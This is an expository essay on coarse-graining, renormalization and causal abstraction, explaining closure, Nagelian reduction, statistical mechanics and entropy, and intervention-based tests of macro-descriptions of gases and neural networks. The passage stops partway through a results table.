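# Coarse-graining, renormalization and statistical mechanics as models for abstracting neural networks

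## Micro-states, macro-descriptions and the question of autonomy

Coarse-graining replaces a detailed description of a system with one that has far fewer variables. A litre of air, for example, holds more than 10²² molecules. A complete classical description would list the position and velocity of every molecule, but an engineer needs little more than the air's temperature, pressure and volume. Statistical mechanics connects the two descriptions. Renormalization, which physicists developed for particle theory and for materials near a phase transition, removes detail in repeated steps and tracks how the description changes. Artificial neural networks also consist of very many interacting parts, and physicists and computer scientists have tried both sets of tools on them, hoping to find a description that leaves out most of the parts and still predicts what the network does.

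A *micro-state* is a complete specification of a system at the finest level one considers, which for the gas means the position and velocity of every molecule. A *macro-description* uses far fewer variables, all computable from the micro-state. The *coarse-graining map* is the function that takes each micro-state to its macro-description. It is many-to-one, since a vast number of molecular arrangements have the same temperature and pressure, so one cannot recover the micro-state from the macro-description.

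### Three candidates for a network's micro-state

A neural network computes an output from an input such as an image or text. Roberts (2021) describes its parts in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*. A neuron takes a weighted sum of incoming signals and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold, though most modern neurons respond in a more graded way. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's signals feed the next until the last layer produces the output. Weights and biases are numbers; weights set the strength of the connections and biases set the thresholds, though writers often call both "weights". The signals that an input produces in the neurons are its activations.

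Training sets a network's weights, usually starting from random values. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs on a set of examples fall from the desired ones. Gradient descent computes which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, moves all the weights a small step in those directions, and repeats. Theorists often study gradient flow, the idealized version in which the steps are infinitely small.

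Anyone who has the file of weights therefore knows the micro-state exactly, which no physicist has ever managed for a gas. Roberts illustrates the limits of this knowledge with GPT-3, a language model from 2020 with 175 billion parameters, or about 700 gigabytes of numbers. Someone with the file still has to run the model to find its output on some input, and even then can't tell why it gave that output. Roberts concludes that the weights are "just not the right set of variables" for understanding the computation.

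Which variables would be right depends on what one takes the system to be, and here writers mean three different things.

One candidate for the micro-state is the network's weights as they change during training. *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the microscopic state as the list of all trainable parameters and time as training time. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) makes the same choice for deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Its macroscopic quantity is the product of all the matrices, which determines the network's output on every input. Many different sets of weights have the same product. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) completes the analogy by treating the learning algorithm as the law of motion and the training data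 as the environment.

A second candidate for the micro-state is the activations on one input. The weights now stay fixed, and layer depth takes the place of time. Song, Li and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, running 96 long documents through language models. At each layer, a model holds thousands of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word), which they reduced to two numbers for the whole document. The first is the distance between the document's average representation and that of the other documents, relative to the spread within the document. The second is the effective number of directions over which the document's tokens spread.

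The third candidate is the fine detail of the data, which is outside the network. *Data coarse graining can improve model performance* (2025) analyses a form of linear regression that discards features of the data before learning, according to their relevance to the task. Discarding more features does not always increase the prediction error.

These are different systems with different laws of motion, or in the case of data, no law of motion until a model is trained on it. A result about one does not carry over to another. Even if a handful of variables predicted the whole course of training, we still wouldn't know whether most of the activations on a given prompt could be ignored. The earlier attempts surveyed in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025) differ in which system they study. Some coarse-grain untrained networks, and others relate training to renormalization of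 the data. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) treats tokens, weights, activations and data as equally in scope. That is reasonable for a research agenda, but anyone making a specific comparison with physics has to state which of them is being coarse-grained.

### Closure

Some macro-descriptions are useless. Robertson (2018), in *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy*, imagines replacing the positions and masses of everybody in Cambridge with the population's centre of mass. This is a valid many-to-one map, but it saves no work if the only way to predict the centre of mass an hour from now is to follow every individual and average again.

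What the centre of mass lacks is *closure*, the property that the macro-variables alone fix how the macro-variables change, whichever micro-state lies beneath. Write x for a micro-state, T for the rule that updates it by one step, and g for the coarse-graining map. The macro-description closes if there is a rule G, acting on macro-descriptions only, such that for every x

g(T(x)) = G(g(x)).

Closure means that updating the micro-state and then coarse-graining (on the left) always gives the same result as coarse-graining first and then updating with the macro-rule (on the right). Butterfield (2012), in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, says that coarse-graining and time-evolution then commute, or that the two levels "mesh". *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) states the same condition in category-theoretic terms. If closure holds for one step from every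 micro-state, it holds for any number of steps, because each step produces another micro-state to which the condition applies.

A system with four states is enough to show how closure can succeed or fail. Suppose it cycles from a to b to c to d and back to a. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) groups a with b and c with d, but one can also group a with c and b with d.

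| Micro-state now | Next micro-state | Groups A = {a, b}, B = {c, d} | Groups P = {a, c}, Q = {b, d} |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | A → A | P → Q |
| b | c | A → B | Q → P |
| c | d | B → B | P → Q |
| d | a | B → A | Q → P |

Someone who knows only that the system is in A cannot predict the next group, because a leads to A and b leads to B, so no rule G exists for that grouping. The rule for P and Q is that they alternate, so an observer who knows the current group can predict every later one without learning the micro-state. Both groupings omit the same amount of information, namely which of two micro-states the system is in.

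To repair the bad grouping, Butterfield considers merging groups until closure holds, but here that puts all four states into one group and leaves nothing to predict. Splitting the groups according to where their members go next leads back to the four original states. Rosas and colleagues point out that keeping a record of the previous step also works. After A and then A, for example, the system must be in b, so B follows. But there are four such two-step records, one for each micro-state, so keeping them restores all the information that the grouping left out.

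Where the law of motion involves chance, closure requires that all the micro-states in a group have the same probability of moving to any given group. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) states Kemeny and Snell's theorem that the future of the groups depends only on the present group, however the system is prepared, if and only if this condition holds. Rosas and colleagues give a second four-state system that satisfies it. From a or b the system jumps to c or d with equal probability, and from c or d it jumps to a or b. A and B therefore alternate with certainty, although every jump between micro-states is random. The same grouping failed on the cycle, so closure depends on both the grouping and the law of motion. Most groupings of such a system break closure.

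In physics, the exact condition is usually not met. Butterfield counts the Boltzmann, Navier–Stokes and diffusion equations, which are among the most important in macroscopic physics, as cases of meshing, but allows that the meshing may last only for a limited time and may fail for a small class of micro-states.

The test can fail even for a network with only two weights. Wang and colleagues take a network whose output is the product of two positive weights, v and w, and train it by gradient flow towards an output of 2. The weights (1, 1) and (2, ½) both give an output of 1, but the output then rises at different rates. The rate is (v² + w²) times the output's distance from the target, which is 2 for the first pair and 4.25 for the second. The output is therefore not closed, because its current value does not determine how it will change. Adding v² + w² as a second macro-variable restores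 closure. But this description uses two variables to replace two weights, so it does not meet Wang and colleagues' further requirement of compression.

Song and colleagues face the same problem with activations. Each layer acts on the full set of activations, so the detail that their two summary numbers omit may influence the next step. They model that influence as a carry-over from the previous layer's movement plus random fluctuation. The fitted carry-over is 0.287 for 156 runs of untrained networks and about zero for eight trained models. In the trained models, the current position is enough to estimate the average next step, and the omitted detail behaves like noise. The fit assumes that all layers follow the same equation. It also covers only the movement of the two numbers, so a model could satisfy it even if the omitted detail determined which word the model produced.

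A closed description can be used for control as well as prediction. Rosas and colleagues compare a closed level to software. The sum that a program computes depends on the two numbers it adds, not on the state of the electrons in the transistors, so whoever sets the numbers controls the result. Researchers can test this idea using causal abstraction, a relation between a detailed causal model and a simpler one in which matching interventions have matching effects.

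### Reduction and autonomy

*Reduction* is the exact or approximate derivation of a higher-level theory from a lower-level one. Butterfield (2011), in *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, defends a version of the philosopher Ernest Nagel's 1961 account. In that account, one defines the higher-level terms using lower-level ones (temperature in terms of molecular motion, for example), adds these definitions to the lower-level theory, and then deduces the higher-level laws. Nagel also allowed cases where the deduction yields only a close approximation of the higher-level law.

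A higher-level theory has *autonomy* when its predictions and explanations would still hold if most of the lower-level detail changed. Autonomy can seem opposed to reduction, and Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of the autonomy of the special sciences (those above fundamental physics), tied it to their irreducibility. His argument relied on *multiple realizability*, which means that systems that differ at the lower level can share a higher-level property or behavior. For example, a padlock and a combination lock can both be locked, and a cockroach and a daffodil can both be biologically fit for very different reasons. Fodor's own example was money. A physical definition of money would be a long list of unlike things joined by "or", and he argued that such a list cannot figure in laws or explanations.

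Butterfield thinks that Elliott Sober refuted this in 1999. A definition that joins many alternatives with "or" is still a definition, and a deduction that uses it may explain the higher-level law perfectly well. A lower-level explanation also doesn't invalidate the higher-level one.

What autonomy amounts to, if it is not irreducibility, is the subject of Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?*. Take a kettle. Let A be the fact that the water boils, B the fact that its temperature is 100°C, and b the exact motion of its molecules. On its own b matters a great deal, since learning it raises the probability of boiling: P(A | b) > P(A). But for somebody who already knows B, it adds nothing:

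P(A | B and b) = P(A | B).

Swapping two water molecules doesn't affect whether a kettle boils. In Robertson's account, the micro-state is relevant on its own but irrelevant once the macro-state is given. This conditional irrelevance comes in degrees. It may be approximate, hold only for a time, or depend on background conditions (water boils at a lower temperature on top of Everest). It may also hold for one fact but not for a related one. Without using quantum mechanics, evolutionary biology explains why European robins migrate, but explaining how they navigate requires it. This suggests assessing conditional irrelevance in neural networks one behavior at a time.

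On this account a theory can be both reducible and autonomous, as the four-state cycle shows. The law that P and Q alternate is reducible because it follows from the cycle and the definitions of P and Q. The same derivation proves that the law is autonomous, because it treats a and c separately and reaches the same result for both, so it does not matter which of them the system is in. The random system, whose groups A and B also alternate, realizes the same law by another mechanism. Robertson adds that a worked-out reduction can show which details matter and for how long.

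Multiple realizability alone does not guarantee closure. David Papineau objected that Fodor assumed the different realizers of a higher-level state would produce the same higher-level result, and Butterfield agrees. Something has to make them do so, and Papineau suggests that in everyday life and the special sciences this is often a selection process that has shaped the higher-level categories. Even where closure holds, it covers only changes of micro-state under one law of motion. Universality, in which systems with different micro-level make-up share the same large-scale behavior, is a stronger kind of independence.

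A coarse-graining map is justified if it yields autonomous dynamics, meaning that the macro-variables evolve in a way that can be described without further reference to the micro-state. A common defence in physics appeals instead to instruments that cannot resolve the finer detail. Robertson rejects this defence because a map fitted to the instruments may well not yield autonomous dynamics, and because physicists choose the maps that work without considering the instruments. The defence is also unavailable for neural networks, since every weight and activation can be read.

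Physical systems also have simplifying structure that neural networks may lack. Roberts counts the parameters needed to specify a theory of N interacting parts. The count is about 2^N if any group of parts may interact, a power of N if the size of the groups is limited, and proportional to N if only neighbours interact. If the interaction is also the same everywhere, a small, fixed number of parameters is enough for a system of any size. Distance also gives physicists a natural order in which to remove detail. In a network, as Greenspan and colleagues observe, "nearby" might refer to adjacent words, related items of data or similar internal representations, and a coarse-graining that uses the wrong one could produce a description harder to understand than the original. Physicists can justify ignoring individual molecules, but it is unclear whether anything comparable justifies ignoring most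 of a network's weights and activations.

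## How statistical mechanics recovers thermodynamics

Physicists can best justify ignoring individual molecules for a dilute gas. Thermodynamics, developed in the nineteenth century, relates a gas's pressure, volume, temperature and entropy without mentioning molecules. Statistical mechanics derives these relations from molecular motion, and the derivation shows what must be true of the molecules for the relations to hold.

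### From collisions to the gas law

The simplest example is the ideal gas law, under which pressure times volume is proportional to temperature for a fixed amount of gas. Tešić derives it in *Confirmation and the Generalized Nagel-Schaffner Model of Reduction* by treating the gas as tiny balls of equal mass that obey Newton's laws and bounce without losing energy.

Put the balls in a cubical box of side L and volume V, and follow one that moves towards the right-hand wall at speed v_x. The bounce reverses this speed, which gives the wall a momentum of 2mv_x. The ball is back after travelling 2L, a time of 2L/v_x later, so its average force on the wall is mv_x²/L. Dividing by the wall's area, L², gives a pressure of mv_x²/V. Adding up all the balls gives

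p = Nm⟨v_x²⟩/V,

where the angle brackets mean an average over the balls. If the motion favours no direction, ⟨v_x²⟩ is a third of the average squared speed ⟨v²⟩. A ball's kinetic energy E is ½mv², so

pV = (2/3)N⟨E⟩.

Temperature is still missing, because Newton's mechanics has no such term. Tešić brings it in with two gases on either side of a frictionless piston. The piston moves until the pressures are equal, but one gas may still consist of a few fast balls and the other of many slow ones. The irregular impacts make the piston jiggle, and the jiggling passes energy across until the average kinetic energy per ball is the same on both sides. In thermodynamics, two bodies that have settled like this have the same temperature. One can therefore set T = (2/3k)⟨E⟩, where the Boltzmann constant k converts energy into degrees, and the result is

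pV = NkT.

One mole of gas contains 6.02 × 10²³ molecules. At 300 K, NkT is about 2,490 joules, so in a volume of 24.9 litres the pressure is about 100 kilopascals, roughly atmospheric pressure. The only information this calculation uses about the molecules' motion is their average kinetic energy.

*Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?* (Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann, 2010) defends an updated version of Nagel's account of reduction, and this derivation fits that account well. One adds assumptions about the set-up (here, elastic bounces and no favoured direction) to the lower-level theory and derives a special result (here, pV = (2/3)N⟨E⟩). One then translates this result using a bridge law, a factual claim that connects the two theories' vocabularies, such as the link between temperature and kinetic energy. The translated result must be strongly analogous to the old law and at least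 as accurate. For the gas law the two are identical, but in other cases physicists derive a corrected law, which also shows why the old one worked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics*, critics find "strong analogy" too vague and dispute whether the second law of thermodynamics is an example of such a reduction.

### The Boltzmann distribution and the partition function

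An average does not show how the energy is spread among the molecules. Ludwig Boltzmann worked out the spread in 1877 by counting arrangements. Suppose three molecules share three units of energy. They can have one unit each in only one way, and one molecule can have all three units in three ways. But they can have two, one and zero units in six ways, so if all ten arrangements are equally likely, this uneven split is the most likely. For a gas, Boltzmann divided the possible positions and velocities of a molecule into small cells, an early use of coarse-graining, and looked for the split with the most arrangements at a fixed total energy. In that split, the number of molecules in a cell is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy of a molecule in the cell. Raising E by kT reduces the number to 37% of its value, and raising it by 10kT reduces it to less than 0.005%.

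Josiah Willard Gibbs applied probabilities to whole systems. An *ensemble* is a probability distribution over the micro-states of the entire gas, which one uses to calculate averages and fluctuations. Erwin Schrödinger described its members as "mental copies" of the one real system. If the gas exchanges energy with surroundings at temperature T, Gibbs's canonical ensemble gives micro-state x the probability

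P(x) = e^(−E(x)/kT)/Z.

Here Z, the *partition function*, is the sum of e^(−E(x)/kT) over all micro-states. It makes the probabilities add up to 1, and most thermodynamic quantities can be calculated from it. With β = 1/kT, the average energy is −d(ln Z)/dβ, and the variance of the energy is the second derivative of ln Z with respect to β. For an ideal gas of single atoms, Z is proportional to V^N β^(−3N/2), which gives an average energy of (3/2)NkT and a variance of (3/2)N(kT)². The pressure is kT times the rate at which ln Z grows with volume, or NkT/V, which is the gas law again, derived without following any collisions.

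Dividing the square root of the variance by the average gives the typical size of the energy fluctuations relative to the energy itself:

√(2/(3N)).

The typical fluctuation in the gas's energy is about 8% of the mean for 100 atoms and about 10⁻¹² of the mean for a mole, which is far too small to notice. Thermodynamics ignores these fluctuations because it gives the gas a single definite energy. Statistical mechanics predicts the size of the resulting error in both cases.

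### What the derivation depends on

These calculations work because of several features of a gas. Anyone treating another system, such as a neural network, the same way has to show that it has these features or find replacements for them.

Fluctuations are small because the energy is a sum of very many contributions of similar size. With a single atom, they would be 82% of the average. Even in a system with many parts, fluctuations can be large if a few parts dominate. If 100 atoms carried nearly all the energy of a mole, the total would fluctuate as much as it does in a gas of 100 atoms. Aleksandr Khinchin proved that averages over time match averages over the ensemble for nearly all micro-states of a large system, but only for quantities that are sums of one contribution per particle. He noted that the result was too narrow for realistic systems.

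If the energies of every pair of atoms had a correlation of just 0.01, the fluctuations would level off at about 8% however many atoms one added, so a mole would be no more predictable than 100 independent atoms. Boltzmann's counting assumes that molecules do not interact, so it is a good approximation for dilute gases but not for liquids or solids. Gibbs's ensembles allow for interactions, but the sum for Z is then much harder to compute. In a star, gravity acts between all the parts, and the star gets hotter as it loses energy. *Stars and steam engines* (Robertson, 2018) examines how far thermodynamics applies to such systems.

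*A justified probability measure.* Every average above depends on how we weight the micro-states. For example, the factor of one third in the gas law came from treating all directions alike. But Newton's laws also permit a gas in which every ball moves only left and right and never hits another. Its pressure would always be three times the predicted value on the two end walls and zero on the other four.

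The traditional justification is ergodicity. A system is ergodic if, in the long run, it spends time in each region of its possible micro-states in proportion to the region's size. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023), many systems, including solids and the ideal gas, are not ergodic, yet statistical mechanics works for them. Ergodicity also concerns averages over infinite time, which never change, whereas experimenters see gases change. Edwin Jaynes proposed instead to consider all the distributions consistent with what one knows and choose the one with the highest entropy, since it assumes the least. But that rule ignores the dynamics, so it can give probability to micro-states that the system can never reach. Physicists therefore have no agreed explanation of why their measures work so well.

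Thermodynamics relies on a gap between fast and slow timescales. A molecule of air collides several billion times a second, while the pressure of a gas behind a slowly moving piston changes over perhaps a second. The molecules have time to redistribute their energy after each small movement of the piston, so the gas's current volume and temperature determine its pressure. If the piston moved as fast as the molecules, the gas next to it would be thinner or denser than the rest, and no single pressure would describe the whole gas. Describing the gas would then require knowing how the piston had moved as well as where it was.

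### Why the second law is harder

The second law of thermodynamics states that the entropy of an isolated system never decreases. Boltzmann's entropy for a macro-state M is

S = k log W,

where W is the volume, in the space of all micro-states, of those that share M. Imagine a box with gas in its left half and nothing in its right. Removing the partition gives every molecule twice as much room, so W grows by a factor of 2^N, and the entropy of a mole rises by Nk ln 2, or 5.8 joules per kelvin. The reverse can happen by chance. For 100 independent molecules, the probability of finding them all on the left is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

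Mechanics alone cannot yield a strict one-way law. Josef Loschmidt objected in 1876 that if one reversed every molecule's velocity, the gas would retrace its path into the left half, as Newton's laws allow. Ernst Zermelo objected in 1896, using a theorem of Henri Poincaré, that an isolated gas in a box must eventually return arbitrarily close to its starting micro-state. For a typical gas this would take longer than the age of the universe, but it would still violate a strict one-way law.

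Boltzmann had seemed to prove such a law in 1872. He derived an equation for how the spread of molecular speeds changes, and showed that the spread always moves towards equilibrium. The derivation assumes that two molecules about to collide have independent velocities. Oscar Lanford later proved that the equation does follow from mechanics for most starting micro-states of a very dilute gas, but only for about two fifths of the average time between a molecule's collisions. About 40% of the molecules would have collided once by then, and a gas takes much longer than that to fill a room. The proof also needs its own version of the independence assumption.

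Robertson's *In Search of the Holy Grail* (2020) distinguishes the second law of thermodynamics from the spontaneous approach to equilibrium, which Harvey Brown and Jos Uffink named the "minus first law". The second law concerns what people can do to a system already in equilibrium, and it implies that some interventions make the initial state irrecoverable. Even a full account of how gases spread would therefore leave the second law unexplained. Most work on irreversibility has been about the minus first law.

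### Why Gibbs entropy needs coarse-graining

Boltzmann's entropy is a property of one system's macro-state. Gibbs defined the entropy of an ensemble as −k times the sum of P(x) log P(x) over the micro-states, which is large when the probability is spread over many micro-states. The two entropies are nearly equal for a large system in equilibrium. In an isolated system, Boltzmann's entropy can rise but Gibbs's cannot, because the laws of motion carry each micro-state to exactly one micro-state and never carry two to the same one. They therefore move the probability around without spreading it more widely.

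Gibbs compared this to stirring a drop of ink into water. The ink stretches into fine threads whose total volume never changes, yet the water looks evenly tinted. Gibbs therefore divided the space of microstates into cells and replaced the probability within each cell by its average. The entropy of the averaged distribution can rise.

A system with eight micro-states illustrates this. At each step, states 1 and 8 stay where they are, while 2 moves to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 4 to 7, 7 to 6 and 6 to 4. No two states lead to the same one, so the rule is reversible. The cells are {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and {7, 8}, and coarse-graining divides each cell's probability equally between its two states. The system starts in state 1 or 2 with equal probability.

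| Step | Possible states | Gibbs entropy | Entropy after coarse-graining once, at this step | Entropy after coarse-graining at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2 | k log 2 | k log 2 | k log 2 |
| 1 | 1, 3 | k log 2 | k log 4 | k log 4 |
| 2 | 1, 5 | k log 2 | k log 4 | k log 8 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | k log 2 | k log 2 | k log 8 |

The Gibbs entropy never changes, because there are always two equally likely states. The last column corresponds to the irreversible equations of statistical mechanics, which in effect discard detail repeatedly. At step 1 it agrees with the previous column, which is computed by following the exact rule and coarse-graining only at the end. At step 2 it is too high, because the averaging has lost the fact that 3 was possible but 4 was not. By step 3 the real system is back where it started, a small example of Poincaré's recurrence theorem, while the last column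 stays at its maximum.

### Ignorance or autonomy

The physicist and philosopher Michael Redhead called coarse-graining one of the most "deceitful artifices" in theoretical physics. Critics complain that the rise in entropy is an illusion, which physicists create by throwing information away at every step. They also complain that people choose the size of the cells, so the entropy depends on that choice and not on the gas. Defending coarse-graining by pointing to the limited precision of instruments invites both complaints, because a better microscope would then make the irreversibility disappear. Jaynes's approach, in which the probabilities describe our knowledge, faces a similar objection, since whether a kettle boils surely doesn't depend on what anyone knows about it.

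Robertson, who rejects the appeal to instruments, defends coarse-graining by working out when it gives autonomous dynamics. Coarse-graining splits the ensemble's probability distribution into a relevant part, which it keeps, and an irrelevant part, which it discards. The exact equation for the relevant part has two terms. One depends on the initial irrelevant part and vanishes if that part is zero. The other depends on the relevant part's history. If the influence of the past fades much faster than the relevant part changes, one can replace this history with the present value. The resulting equation involves only the relevant part and is irreversible.

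Both conditions depend on the system and the chosen variables, not on the observer. When they hold, following the exact laws and coarse-graining once at the end gives the same answer as coarse-graining at every step. The entropy then rises even if we coarse-grain only once for each time of interest, so repeatedly discarding information can't be the cause. The choice of cells is also constrained, because cells that are much too large can break the agreement.

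The hardest case for this defence is the spin echo, which Erwin Hahn demonstrated in 1950. Atomic spins in a magnetic field drift out of step until they look disordered. A radio pulse then makes them realign and emit a signal, which would be impossible if the order had been lost. The coarse-grained description discards the correlations that produce this echo. John Blatt, and later Redhead with Katinka Ridderbos, took this as a reason to reject coarse-graining altogether. Robertson replies that the conditions for autonomy clearly fail here, so we shouldn't expect coarse-graining to work.

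That reply is fair, but it makes the justification depend on the case. Robertson can only answer that "nature is kind" when asked why spin echoes are the exception, and concedes that the criterion won't help physicists find new coarse-graining maps. The method also assumes a direction of time. The same recipe run backwards predicts that entropy was higher in the past, which is false, so physicists have to add an assumption about the initial state. Some apply this assumption to the beginning of the universe. In the method's favour, te Vrugt (2021) stresses how successfully modern theories predict the approach to equilibrium quantitatively, despite the philosophical objections.

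### A corrected thermodynamics

The thermodynamics that physicists recover from statistical mechanics differs slightly from the theory they set out to derive. The energy of a gas at fixed temperature fluctuates by a calculable amount. Entropy almost always rises, and a system spends most of its time in equilibrium but occasionally departs from it. The philosopher Craig Callender advises against taking thermodynamics "too seriously" where it conflicts with these results. The ideal gas law holds only for a dilute gas, and the irreversible equations hold only over times much longer than the time microscopic memory takes to fade and much shorter than the Poincaré recurrence time. Fluctuations vanish only in the limit of infinitely many particles, and philosophers dispute the role of this idealization in reduction.

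Thermodynamics remains in use after the reduction partly because it is convenient. Some philosophers also argue, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that statistical mechanics needs thermodynamics as a framework for its results. In the piston argument, for example, the equality of average kinetic energies follows from mechanics, but the idea that bodies in equilibrium share a temperature came from thermodynamics.

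## Testing a macro-description by intervention, from gases to transformers

Engineers use the gas law to predict the pressure of a gas they leave alone, and also to predict what will happen if they heat the gas or halve its volume. A macro-description can be accurate for an undisturbed system but wrong about the effects of an intervention. For example, if two quantities have always risen and fallen together, either one predicts the other, but only until somebody changes one of them separately. Closure concerns a system that follows its own law of motion, while causal abstraction also requires the macro-description to predict the effects of interventions correctly.

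### Matching interventions

The theory describes both levels with structural causal models. Such a model has a set of variables and an equation for each one that computes its value from its direct causes and possibly random noise. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. In a neural network, the variables could be activations, and an intervention would overwrite one of them during a computation.

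Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, use a widely adopted form of the definition. Call the micro-model M and the macro-model E. A *variable map* assigns each micro-variable to one macro-variable or leaves it unmapped. A *value map* for each macro-variable computes its value from the micro-variables assigned to it. Together these make up the coarse-graining map τ. A micro-intervention μ matches a macro-intervention ν if τ turns the values that μ sets into the values that ν sets. If E involves no chance, it is a causal abstraction of M when, for every matching pair,

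τ(M after do(μ)) = E after do(ν).

Textbooks draw this as a square, with M along the bottom, E along the top and τ running up both sides. The diagram commutes if both routes from the bottom left corner to the top right always give the same value. This is the same requirement as closure, except that it starts from an intervention. Many micro-interventions match each macro-intervention, and the equation must hold for all of them.

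### Why averages are delicate

Averages often fail this test. Suppose Z = W₁ + 3W₂, and the macro-description replaces W₁ and W₂ with their mean. There are many ways to set the mean to 1:

| W₁, W₂ | Z = W₁ + 3W₂ | Z = 2W₁ + 2W₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2, 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0, 2 | 6 | 4 |

With unequal coefficients, setting the mean to 1 has no definite effect on Z. Passive observation may never reveal this. If W₁ and W₂ are equal whenever nobody intervenes, the rule "Z is four times the mean" fits the data perfectly.

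Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, proved when averaging is safe in a linear model. Let there be n causes W_j and m effects Z_i, with

Z_i = Σ_j A_ij W_j + noise.

Suppose every cause has the same total influence a on the effects, so that each column of the matrix A sums to a. Adding up all the effects then gives a times the sum of the causes, plus noise, and dividing by m gives

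mean of Z = (an/m) × mean of W + mean noise.

The published theorem omits the factor n, but *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) includes it when restating the theorem. In the right-hand column of the table, n = 2, m = 1 and a = 2, so the mean of W is multiplied by 4. The individual influences may differ as long as the totals agree. Whether the totals agree depends on how the system is wired, so no choice of averaging method can make them agree.

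Total cholesterol is a real case where the condition fails. In trials of diets that raised or lowered it, some researchers found that higher cholesterol increased heart disease, while others found that it reduced it. Rubenstein and colleagues attribute the conflict to the total combining two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the heart. One diet can therefore increase heart disease while another reduces it, even if both raise the total equally.

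Even the direction of causation between macro-variables can depend on which variables someone can change. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) gives an example with four variables, where X₁ determines Y₁ and Y₂ determines X₂. The macro-variables are the mean of the X's and the mean of the Y's. Somebody who can only change X₁ and Y₁ will find that the X mean affects the Y mean and not the other way round, while somebody who can only change X₂ and Y₂ will find the opposite. Both are right about the effects of their own actions, so whether X causes Y at the macro-level has no answer until one specifies which actions are available.

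### What it means to set the temperature

The same problem arises for temperature. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, point out that one could "set" a thermometer reading without warming the room, by holding a lighter next to the thermometer or taping its needle in place. Even if temperature means the average kinetic energy of the air, one could reach the right average by superheating one corner and freezing the rest.

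Rubenstein and colleagues deal with this by including a list of allowed interventions in the model. If the only permitted way to change W₁ and W₂ is to set them to the same value, "Z is four times the mean" becomes exactly true for the first equation in the table. The macro-model then does not cover other interventions. Their definition also lets the modeller choose which macro-intervention each micro-intervention corresponds to. Beckers and Halpern find this too permissive, because a convenient choice can hide important differences between the two models. They derive the correspondence from the value map instead. Setting W₁ alone then matches no intervention on the mean, because it leaves the mean undetermined.

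A less rigid approach is to ask how likely each micro-intervention is. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, note that a heater with a fan will most likely spread the heat fairly evenly. They put a probability distribution over the micro-interventions that could carry out each macro-intervention, and calculate the expected gap between the two routes around the square. The macro-model's error is the largest expected gap over all macro-interventions. Suppose the rule is again "Z is four times the mean", and people set the mean to 1. If they use (1, 1) 90% of the time and (2, 0) and (0, 2) 5% of the time each, the expected gap is 0.2. If all three are equally likely, the expected gap for the same system and macro-model is 1.33.

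Physicists know roughly which interventions to expect on a gas, since people heat or compress it and then let it settle. In a neural network, a researcher can overwrite any activation with any number, including combinations that no input would produce. The definition leaves open whether a macro-description of the network must still hold for such combinations.

### Ten systems under one definition

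Méloux and colleagues built a benchmark of ten simulated systems with accepted macro-descriptions: a gas, heat flow in one and two dimensions, a magnet, predators and prey, a gene network, a logic circuit, a transistor circuit, a microprocessor and a small transformer (the type of network behind modern language models). For each system, they specified the two models, the map between them and ways to make the description wrong. They then compared more than thirty metrics that might distinguish valid descriptions from invalid ones.

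Their own metric, the causal abstraction error, is the average mismatch between the two models under sampled pairs of matching interventions. It includes a *faithfulness test*, which puts random values into the unmapped variables. Leaving a variable out of an explanation implies that it has no influence, so any resulting change in the macro-variables counts as an error. The other metrics compare outputs on ordinary inputs, sensitivity to changes in the inputs, or the information that the internal states contain. Only causal metrics that included the faithfulness test reliably separated valid from invalid descriptions.

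Six small models that the researchers built show why. In one, x determines m = 2x, and m determines z = m + 3. A false explanation has m = 3x and z = (2/3)m + 3. Both give z = 2x + 3 for every input, but setting m to 6 makes z 9 in the real system and 7 according to the explanation. In another model, the explanation omits two variables, a and b. In the broken version, the output is 1 if m is 1 or if exactly one of a and b is 1. The second condition doesn't affect the output in ordinary operation, and only a test that scrambles a and b separately can expose it. The causal abstraction error detected all six faults, while interchange intervention accuracy, a measure developed for neural networks, detected two. This second measure copies internal values from a run on one input into a run on another, and checks only whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

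The comparison somewhat favored testing by intervention, since the six faults were designed to violate causal abstraction in ways that ordinary data would not reveal. One fault is also debatable, because the true and false models differ only at a value of m that no input produces. The metric detects the difference by forcing m to that value, but someone who cares only about natural inputs could reasonably call both explanations correct.

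### What the gas and the transformer show

The gas consists of 128 particles with Lennard-Jones forces, which attract at moderate distances and repel at short ones. The main test treats volume and temperature as causes of pressure and compares the ideal gas law with the van der Waals equation, which corrects for the particles' size and attraction. Errors range from 0, which is perfect, to 1. Density and temperature are in the simulation's own units.

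| Condition | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals |
|---|---|---|
| Dilute gas (density 0.05, temperature 3.42) | 0.023 | 0.014 |
| Density above 0.45 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Temperature below 1 | about 0.8 | about 0.8 |
| Gas out of equilibrium | 0.592 | 0.589 |

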